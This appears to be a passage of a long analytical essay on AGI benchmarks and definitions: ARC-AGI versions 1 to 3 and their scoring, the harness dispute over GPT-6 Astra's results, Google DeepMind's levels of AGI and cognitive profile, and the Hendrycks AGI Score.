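By then the puzzles had known flaws. The entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force, trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fit. Over the years, competitors had also received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. The human baseline came from only two people, who scored 97 and 98 per cent. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of the puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning.

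ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may combine several rules, require steps that each depend on the one before, or apply a rule differently depending on the context. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmarks, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final evaluation sets, and about three-quarters of all attempts succeeded.

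In May 2025 the best models scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5 per cent as noise. By July 2026 the best score had reached 92.5 per cent, according to the foundation's results page *GPT-5.6 Series*.

The foundation interprets this rise in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it credits the first two versions with detecting the arrival of models that could reason about new problems. But it also believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the models no longer had to adapt much. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times. This would be a new way to gain skill through more training rather than more efficient learning.

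It cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

### Version 3: games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet listed the static format among his benchmark's weaknesses and suggested an interactive one. The foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 original games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.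 The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition, in which entries run offline on a single graphics processor. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The foundation does not accept results on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI. To show why, it published a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. Outside researchers still have little choice but to use the public games, as *Schema* (2026) does, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use.

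### How the games are scored

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The human baseline, *h*, is the middle person's number, or with an even number of people, the higher of the two middle numbers. If an AI system completes the level in *a* actions, its level score is:

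min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)²)

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow up to 132 per cent for a level, but the paper's text gives the limit as 115 per cent, as does the version of the official rule in *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for such games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves.

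The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system completes the first three levels of a six-level game. On level 1 it needs 8 actions against a baseline of 10, which would earn 156 per cent, but the limit cuts this to 115. It matches the baseline on level 2, for 100 per cent, and takes twice the baseline number of actions on level 3, for 25 per cent. The weighted sum is 1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.9. The weights of all six levels add up to 21, so the system scores 18.6 per cent for the game. It could not have scored more than 6 ÷ 21, or 28.6 per cent, by completing only three levels, however efficiently it played.

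To save money, the foundation stops a run when the system has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because the system would earn at most 4 per cent for that level. But a system stopped on level 1 because it explored a lot cannot attempt the later levels, which count for most of the score, even if it would have played them well.

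A typical person would score below 100 per cent. That score requires a player to be about as efficient on each level as the median person who completed it, and many people didn't complete them all. Using logs of human play, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible, because people who gave up got nothing for the remaining levels and slow players lost credit quickly. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two people out of ten finished each one.

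### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to the foundation's results page. On 3 September the foundation published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, each obtained with a different harness.

The difference goes back to July, when OpenAI's staff looked at the game records to find out why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid.

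OpenAI reran the public games with two features it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

For Astra, the foundation ran both kinds of test on the 55 games reserved for commercial models. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how much the model reasons (costs here are to the nearest hundred dollars):

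| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

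With the Provider Adapter, the scores are all too close to the ceiling to show whether more reasoning helps. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helps, though Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The bottom row suggests that the gain from the Provider Adapter doesn't come only from keeping private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little of it to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points, presumably because the model had better access to the history of the game.

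TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. TNW is right about this, but its headline goes too far, because the model made a big difference as well as the harness. Sol had much the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent, on easier games.

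ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It found that once frontier models have worked out the rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people do.

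The score measures efficiency only by the number of moves. At its best score, Astra cost about 340 dollars per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly 13 dollars per game attempted, plus bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper treats the cost of computation as a separate kind of efficiency, so leaving it out of the score is consistent with his definition. The score also leaves out priors, the other half of the formula's denominator, which is a bigger gap. The foundation tries to keep priors small by hiding its games and making them unlike the public ones. Even so, a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would get the same score for the same number of moves as one that had never seen anything like them, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to check whether it had such practice.

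Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard for models. The models in these tests read the grid as text, whereas people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent. That result shows the model could read that game, but it still scored zero on another game with the same harness.

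### Testing the model or the whole system

The foundation uses a common, minimal harness because differences in scores are easier to attribute to the models when every model gets the same prompt and no added tools. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize gave this answer to OpenAI in July, and that the two sides also disagreed about whether the tests had used an outdated OpenAI interface. The foundation's other reason is that it thinks a real AGI would not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task.

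The foundation's best evidence against elaborate harnesses comes from an experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*. Researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and the foundation then tested them on the whole public set. A harness could bring a model close to a perfect score on one game and make no difference on another. The researchers had probably built in strategies that suited some games. If so, a high score partly measures their ingenuity.

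Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, want to test the whole system as people use it. They expect it to become harder to isolate the core model, partly because companies often don't disclose how their products work internally. They also note that the human brain has interconnected systems and modules too. They admit that tools can spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they want the human comparison group to have the same tools.

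ARC-AGI-3's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but in a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The Provider Adapter manages memory but doesn't supply strategies for the games, so the experiment with the three public games is weak evidence against it. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so 99.9 per cent seems the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, though the Standard harness probably favours models that write good notes to themselves.

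It may soon be impossible to test models separately from the techniques used in harnesses. The foundation expects commercial models to incorporate the best general ideas from harnesses, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1. The foundation now reports scores both with and without a harness on its leaderboard.

### Do the goalposts move?

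People often complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide the test never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, called this the "AI effect". The ARC-AGI series looks open to the same complaint, since the foundation has released a harder version each time models improved.

Chollet argued in a 2019 paper that when a program wins at chess, the intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote it, and that critics who refuse to call the program intelligent are being consistent. This argument works for chess but is harder to apply to ARC, which he designed to test the ability to learn. In the same paper, he suggested that a program matching people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called that claim "highly speculative" and warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts.

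The dates support his account of the new versions. He and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when AI was nowhere near solving the first version, and he had proposed an interactive format two years earlier. The aim has also stayed much the same. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap, which changes as AI improves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI". As long as designers can easily find such tasks, AI has not matched people in general, and a new version is a fair way to show that.

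But the rule also means that a new version will start with low scores, because its designers look for tasks that current models fail. The 0.50 per cent score of March 2026 did not measure how far away AGI was, and less than six months later a model had reached 99.9 per cent.

The complaint applies more strongly to how the foundation presented the scores. It wanted its official leaderboard to help the public sense how close AI was to human-level general intelligence. When Astra reached the top, ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, that it had always said a perfect score would not prove this, and that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. These points are reasonable, but if a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is AGI, the public can't tell from a score of 60 per cent how close it is.

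The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. An ordinary person can't do either in a twenty-minute session at a testing centre. If the next version tests these abilities, the foundation can no longer say that it is only tracking what people find easy, and it will find the charge of moving the goalposts much harder to answer.

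## Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profile

ARC-AGI mainly tests one ability, learning, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a system can do the many other things people can. Google DeepMind has published two frameworks that try to cover that whole range. The first, from 2023, ranks AI systems by level. The second, from March 2026, reports a system's results on ten mental abilities separately, without adding them into a total score.

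### The ladder

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI, including Turing's test and OpenAI's charter, and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should cover both how well the system performs and how many things it can do. It should require mental tasks, including learning new ones, but not physical tasks. It should require only that the system be capable of the work, since laws or public opinion may stop anyone from using it. It should be tested with tasks people value in real life, even if they are hard to mark. It should describe stages, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

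The framework classifies systems by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. The performance thresholds are percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 per cent of the comparison group.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
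| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

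In September 2025 Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them "Emerging AGI".

The levels make some disputes easier to follow, because two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI could still agree that it was at Level 1. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI corresponds to Level 1, while Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4. They consider Level 2 the closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, including that of Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper.

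Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from people doing everything themselves to an AI agent acting alone. OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. Under DeepMind's scheme, a system could still count as AGI if the company that owned it used it only as a tool.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that the 2025 update still rates AI systems as Emerging, as the first placement did, and not yet Competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the systems of about 2024 the same rating. But the update is about a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Todd was also writing before Astra's release when he argued that nearly everyone was still better than AI at running projects that last several days, judging how sure they are and learning from long experience.

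### Why the level remains open

Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark for their levels, so nobody can look up a new model's level. They thought creating one was too complex for a single group and wanted a test that people could keep adding tasks to. They left open which tasks it should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

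Morris and colleagues' paper contains several pass rules that can give different answers. A hypothetical system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 out of 100 tasks is Competent under the rule of "most tasks". But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, and the system would still be Emerging if the cut-off were 90%. They also say that a system fails to reach a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Under that rule, the result depends on what the other 20 tasks are.

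*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind paper, suggests a stricter reading of the levels. It describes a system's level as a floor of capability, with the system's particular strengths above it. If the floor has to hold across all skills, one serious weakness keeps a system at a low level however well it does on mathematics and coding exams. The paper adds that a system with uneven abilities could still transform parts of the economy long before its floor reached AGI.

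The phrase "skilled adults" causes a similar problem. Morris and colleagues mean adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is clear for literacy, but many skills come in degrees. The comparison group for programming could be everyone who has finished a beginners' course or only people who program for a living. A system might beat 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, so it would be rated Competent against the first and Emerging against the second.

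It is easy to compare a system with the wrong group of people, as one of the ladder's own examples shows. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator Dall-E 2 was Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But the Expert threshold is the 90th percentile of people who can draw well, and most people can't. Dall-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers, so it might have ranked much lower among competent illustrators. The placements were only meant to be approximate, but this one could be wrong by a level or more.

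*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that phrases such as "better than the average human" also leave the conditions of the comparison unstated, including what each side has access to and how much effort goes in. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans may use tools. They suggest that this may depend on the task, and that a self-driving car, for example, is best compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. On the machine's side, they thought Dall-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

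The table has only two settings for generality. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five grades, based on how many tasks a system masters. This criticism is fairer to the table than to the text, where Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, a range that can be any size. Still, a system that is Expert at a third of all mental tasks has no obvious place in the table, because it is much too broad for the narrow column and falls short of the "most tasks" that the other column requires.

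### Ten faculties

The March 2026 framework lists the abilities to test, which is one of the things the ladder left open. Burnell and colleagues took them from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of the ten are basic faculties, and the last two are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | One of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Telling speakers apart by their voices |
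| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Operating a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters for the task | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning a task by watching someone do it |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for what one sees |
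| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that one's answer is right |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and mental flexibility | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | Devising a scientific experiment |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social situations and responding to them | Working out what someone else believes |

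The list describes results, which a machine may reach by any mechanism. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

Some of the faculties are hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues count it as a failure of learning if a system recalls old facts perfectly but can't replace one that has changed, and as a failure of memory if it takes in the new fact but later loses it. Creativity is not a separate faculty, partly because judging the quality of something entirely new is so subjective. Speed isn't one either, since it depends on hardware as well as thinking, but they want testers to measure it for every faculty. They list persuasion and deception as social skills and warn that these can be harmful.

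### The three-stage protocol

In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each faculty needs tasks that isolate it, so that a poor result points to a particular weakness. The tasks should be held out, and an independent body should audit them and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, because some things people find easy are hard for machines. They should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it must write an answer.

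In the second stage, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues set this minimum because many real tasks depend on knowledge that people acquire by the end of upper secondary school. This sample is much easier to outperform than the skilled adults used for comparison in DeepMind's levels. A system could reason better than 90 per cent of the sample and still do worse than the median accountant or engineer at the reasoning their jobs require.

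In the third stage, testers combine the task results into one score per faculty, for the system and for each person, and calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The simplest method is to average the results. Burnell and colleagues think a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability could be more reliable. Either way, they want a margin of error on every score, because tasks may be badly written or test the wrong thing, and because a model's results vary by chance.

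The result is ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns. A system below the median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions about such a system, because even a good sample won't include the full range of human ability. They don't say which pattern would make a system AGI.

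Few people would fit the second pattern. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, only one person in eleven would do so. Most people would therefore fit the first pattern, which has significant weaknesses. The standard makes sense for judging whether a machine covers the range of human ability, but it requires a more even set of abilities than most people have.

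### What a total hides

Here are invented profiles of two systems, with percentiles for each faculty:

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70 | 62 |
| Generation | 90 | 66 |
| Attention | 60 | 60 |
| Learning | 15 | 64 |
| Memory | 85 | 68 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 65 |
| Metacognition | 10 | 61 |
| Executive functions | 55 | 63 |
| Problem solving | 95 | 67 |
| Social cognition | 65 | 64 |
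| **Average** | **64** | **64** |

Systems A and B have the same average, but an employer would notice the difference within a week. System A writes an excellent report on Monday. On Tuesday its manager explains that the client wants the figures in a different form, but on Wednesday it repeats the mistake. It is also as confident about its wrong answers as about its right ones, so somebody has to check everything. System B's report is only fairly good, but it takes corrections and says when it is unsure.

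The average is also a poor guide to what a developer should fix. Raising A's generation and reasoning scores to 99 would add 1.3 points to its average but leave both weaknesses in place. This is why Burnell and colleagues report a profile. The AGI Score, a rival proposal from 2025, instead adds scores for ten abilities into one percentage.

A profile also has a drawback, because it depends heavily on the lowest score. If each of B's percentiles has a margin of error of 20 points, the true value of every one could be below the median. Even a system that is above the median on all ten faculties has ten chances to score below it through bad luck or a badly designed test. An average is less sensitive to such errors because some of them cancel out.

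### Missing tests and a few real numbers

All three profiles in the March paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that large gaps remain for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Both of System A's weaknesses are in the areas with large gaps, so existing benchmarks could easily miss them.

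In the January paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues apply a similar principle to real scores, but for only two tests. For each test, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the human scores. They limit the result to between −3 and 3 so that one very large strength doesn't outweigh everything else. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it scored 41 per cent, against a human average of 64.2 and a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16 per cent of people. The results for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, were 2.29 on AIME 2025 and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1.

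Morris and colleagues then calculate a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's results across the tests. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models, mainly because the newer one did much better on the puzzles. A lower index doesn't necessarily mean progress, since a system that is equally bad at everything has an index of 0. The figures also mix two comparison groups, because the paper treats the mathematics contestants as experts and the puzzle solvers as ordinary people. Against ordinary people, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2.0. Morris and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration of the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks.

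In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the four neglected faculties and of executive functions.

One of the winners was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that test executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes how he and a partner built it. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to change plans. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

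This is a neat example of a model that fails to be flexible even though it can reason about its own error. But zxsimon tried the games on only five people, far short of the large representative sample that the protocol requires. He also points out that nobody knows whether a model that does well on Turn Bench will do well at real work, and that a different prompt might change the result.

His other entry was about metacognition, which his notes show is hard to test. A model can state how confident it is, but the number it gives may have nothing to do with how it acts. He therefore considered betting games, in which a model can answer a question or decline. Suppose a right answer wins one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent sure, so its choice reveals something about its confidence.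 The method assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points, which is uncertain.

### Are human faculties the right categories?

Psychologists developed these categories to describe people, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for AI, and they are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit the list. Some systems already perceive their surroundings by laser or generate images directly, which no human can do. The January paper, which Burnell co-wrote, warns of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which testers look only for human-like strengths and weaknesses.

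Google DeepMind's researchers respond to the worry about missing abilities by saying that they wanted a practical starting point, not a final theory of the mind, and that they will revise the list as machines change. They also use human ability as the reference point because they want to know how far AI is from matching it. This answers the worry fairly well. Finding out whether a machine can do everything people can doesn't require testing abilities people lack, such as laser vision, though assessing its dangers might.

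The cognitive profile does less to address the worry that abilities grouped under one faculty may not go together in a machine. People who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, so a single score is a useful summary of a person's memory. A language model may know more facts than any human but remember nothing of yesterday's conversation. Averaging scores for these two abilities could give it a respectable memory score that describes neither, and the profile would then have the same fault as the total it was meant to replace. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure only how well a machine keeps track of information, not how its memory works. This avoids forcing human mechanisms onto machines, but it doesn't ensure that a machine good at one kind of memory is good at the others.

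Researchers could check this by giving many models several tests of each faculty and seeing whether the results agree with one another and predict performance on real tasks. Burnell and colleagues accept that the link to real work still needs evidence, and they say that a company deploying a system must test it on the actual job, whatever its profile.

The January paper discusses using practical skills, such as writing or coding, instead of mental faculties, because users understand them more easily. But one official American list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Testing them all is impractical, and anyone who shortens the list has to justify what they leave out. The skills that employers want may also change as AI takes over some of the work, whereas a list of mental faculties should last longer.

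## The AGI Score: ten abilities added into one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. It combines ten abilities into one AGI Score from 0 to 100 per cent, and a system that reaches 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Google DeepMind's cognitive profile, published five months after the paper, has no overall score.

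The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. They compare AI with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people, and they don't treat the score as a forecast of automation. A system could score 100 per cent and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because many jobs also require specialised training.

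### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The ten abilities come from a theory of human intelligence named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For more than a century, researchers have given people large collections of mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability.

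The theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, which reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to psychologists who dispute it. Krakauer remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the psychological research on it. The AGI Score is an exception, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of its authors.

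*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. The AGI Score has no counterpart for smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement or physical coordination, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the body.

### How a model earns its points

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which testers divide among narrower skills.

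| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describing the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving competition-level geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out what a shopper can't know about a tin of crisps | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
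| Long-term memory storage | Reciting a limerick it heard two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Naming the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

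The scoring rules differ by skill. A model gets both points for science if it earns the top mark in two of three subjects on the American exams that let school pupils gain university credit. Four points depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of shapes. Testers present the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, and for each format a model gets one point if it beats the median person, or two if it reaches the 90th percentile.

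A model that scores zero on an ability often has some of it but missed the pass mark. For example, a model earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests clock reading. A model that passes four of the five gets zero, the same as a model that cannot process images. Avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) is worth four points, and a model gets none of them if it makes up answers to 5 per cent or more of the questions in a factual quiz.

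Hendrycks and colleagues supply descriptions, sample tasks and some pass marks on existing benchmarks instead of a fixed set of questions, and expect people to test models by hand with the best material available at the time. Testers can replace a leaked or faulty test, which avoids some of the problems of fixed exams. But two testers may reach different totals for the same model, and the paper gives no figures on how closely they would agree.

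GPT-5 has two published totals, 58 and 57 per cent. The paper's abstract and summary table give 58, with 5 points for working memory, but the detailed working memory scores add up to 4. That lowers the total to 57, the figure on Hendrycks and colleagues' website.

In August 2026 the website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official AGI Score. GPT-5's scores on some abilities are probably a poor guide to how these newer models would do. For example, GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which the paper tests with a card game whose sorting rule changes without warning. The paper relates adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark suggest that current models would do much better.

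### Why GPT-5 got nothing for memory storage

A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the text and other material it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory. To test long-term storage, they require testers to ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Most of the sample tasks also require a period of other activity between learning and testing. In one, the system learns a cipher and must use it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it must remember a week later that the user always wants to sign emails to a partner with "Love".

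GPT-5 starts each session without the contents of the last one, and talking to a user does not change what it learned in training. It therefore got no points for storage, however well it handled a long document within a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inability to retain new information perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI and compare it to amnesia.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that strength in one ability can mask a weakness in another, and they call workarounds that do this "capability contortions". One example is pasting an entire codebase into a model's context window, which uses a large working memory to make up for the lack of long-term memory. Another is letting the model search the internet or a database, which hides its tendency to invent facts and its lack of any memory of its own experience. They think these workarounds mislead people about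 how close AGI is. They expect a real solution for long-term memory to look more like a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience.

The AGI Score differs most from Google DeepMind's framework on this point. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system that people use, which would include a chatbot that keeps notes about its users and rereads them. The AGI Score bans external tools, but it isn't clear whether the ban covers those notes. People also rely on written notes, and that isn't considered a contortion.

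The best reason to distrust the workarounds is a practical one from Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that long context windows are expensive, can overload the model's attention and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a system that depends on long context windows should fail the storage tasks even when testers allow it to use those windows. Testing models both with and without notes would show whether this is true, but the current rule is more or less based on the assumption that it is.

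### Does an educated adult score 100 per cent?

In the paper, a score of 100 per cent represents someone "highly proficient" in all the areas tested, and a university degree would not be enough to reach it. This is a higher standard than the human level, which is how Todd describes 100 per cent and how most readers would understand the definition.

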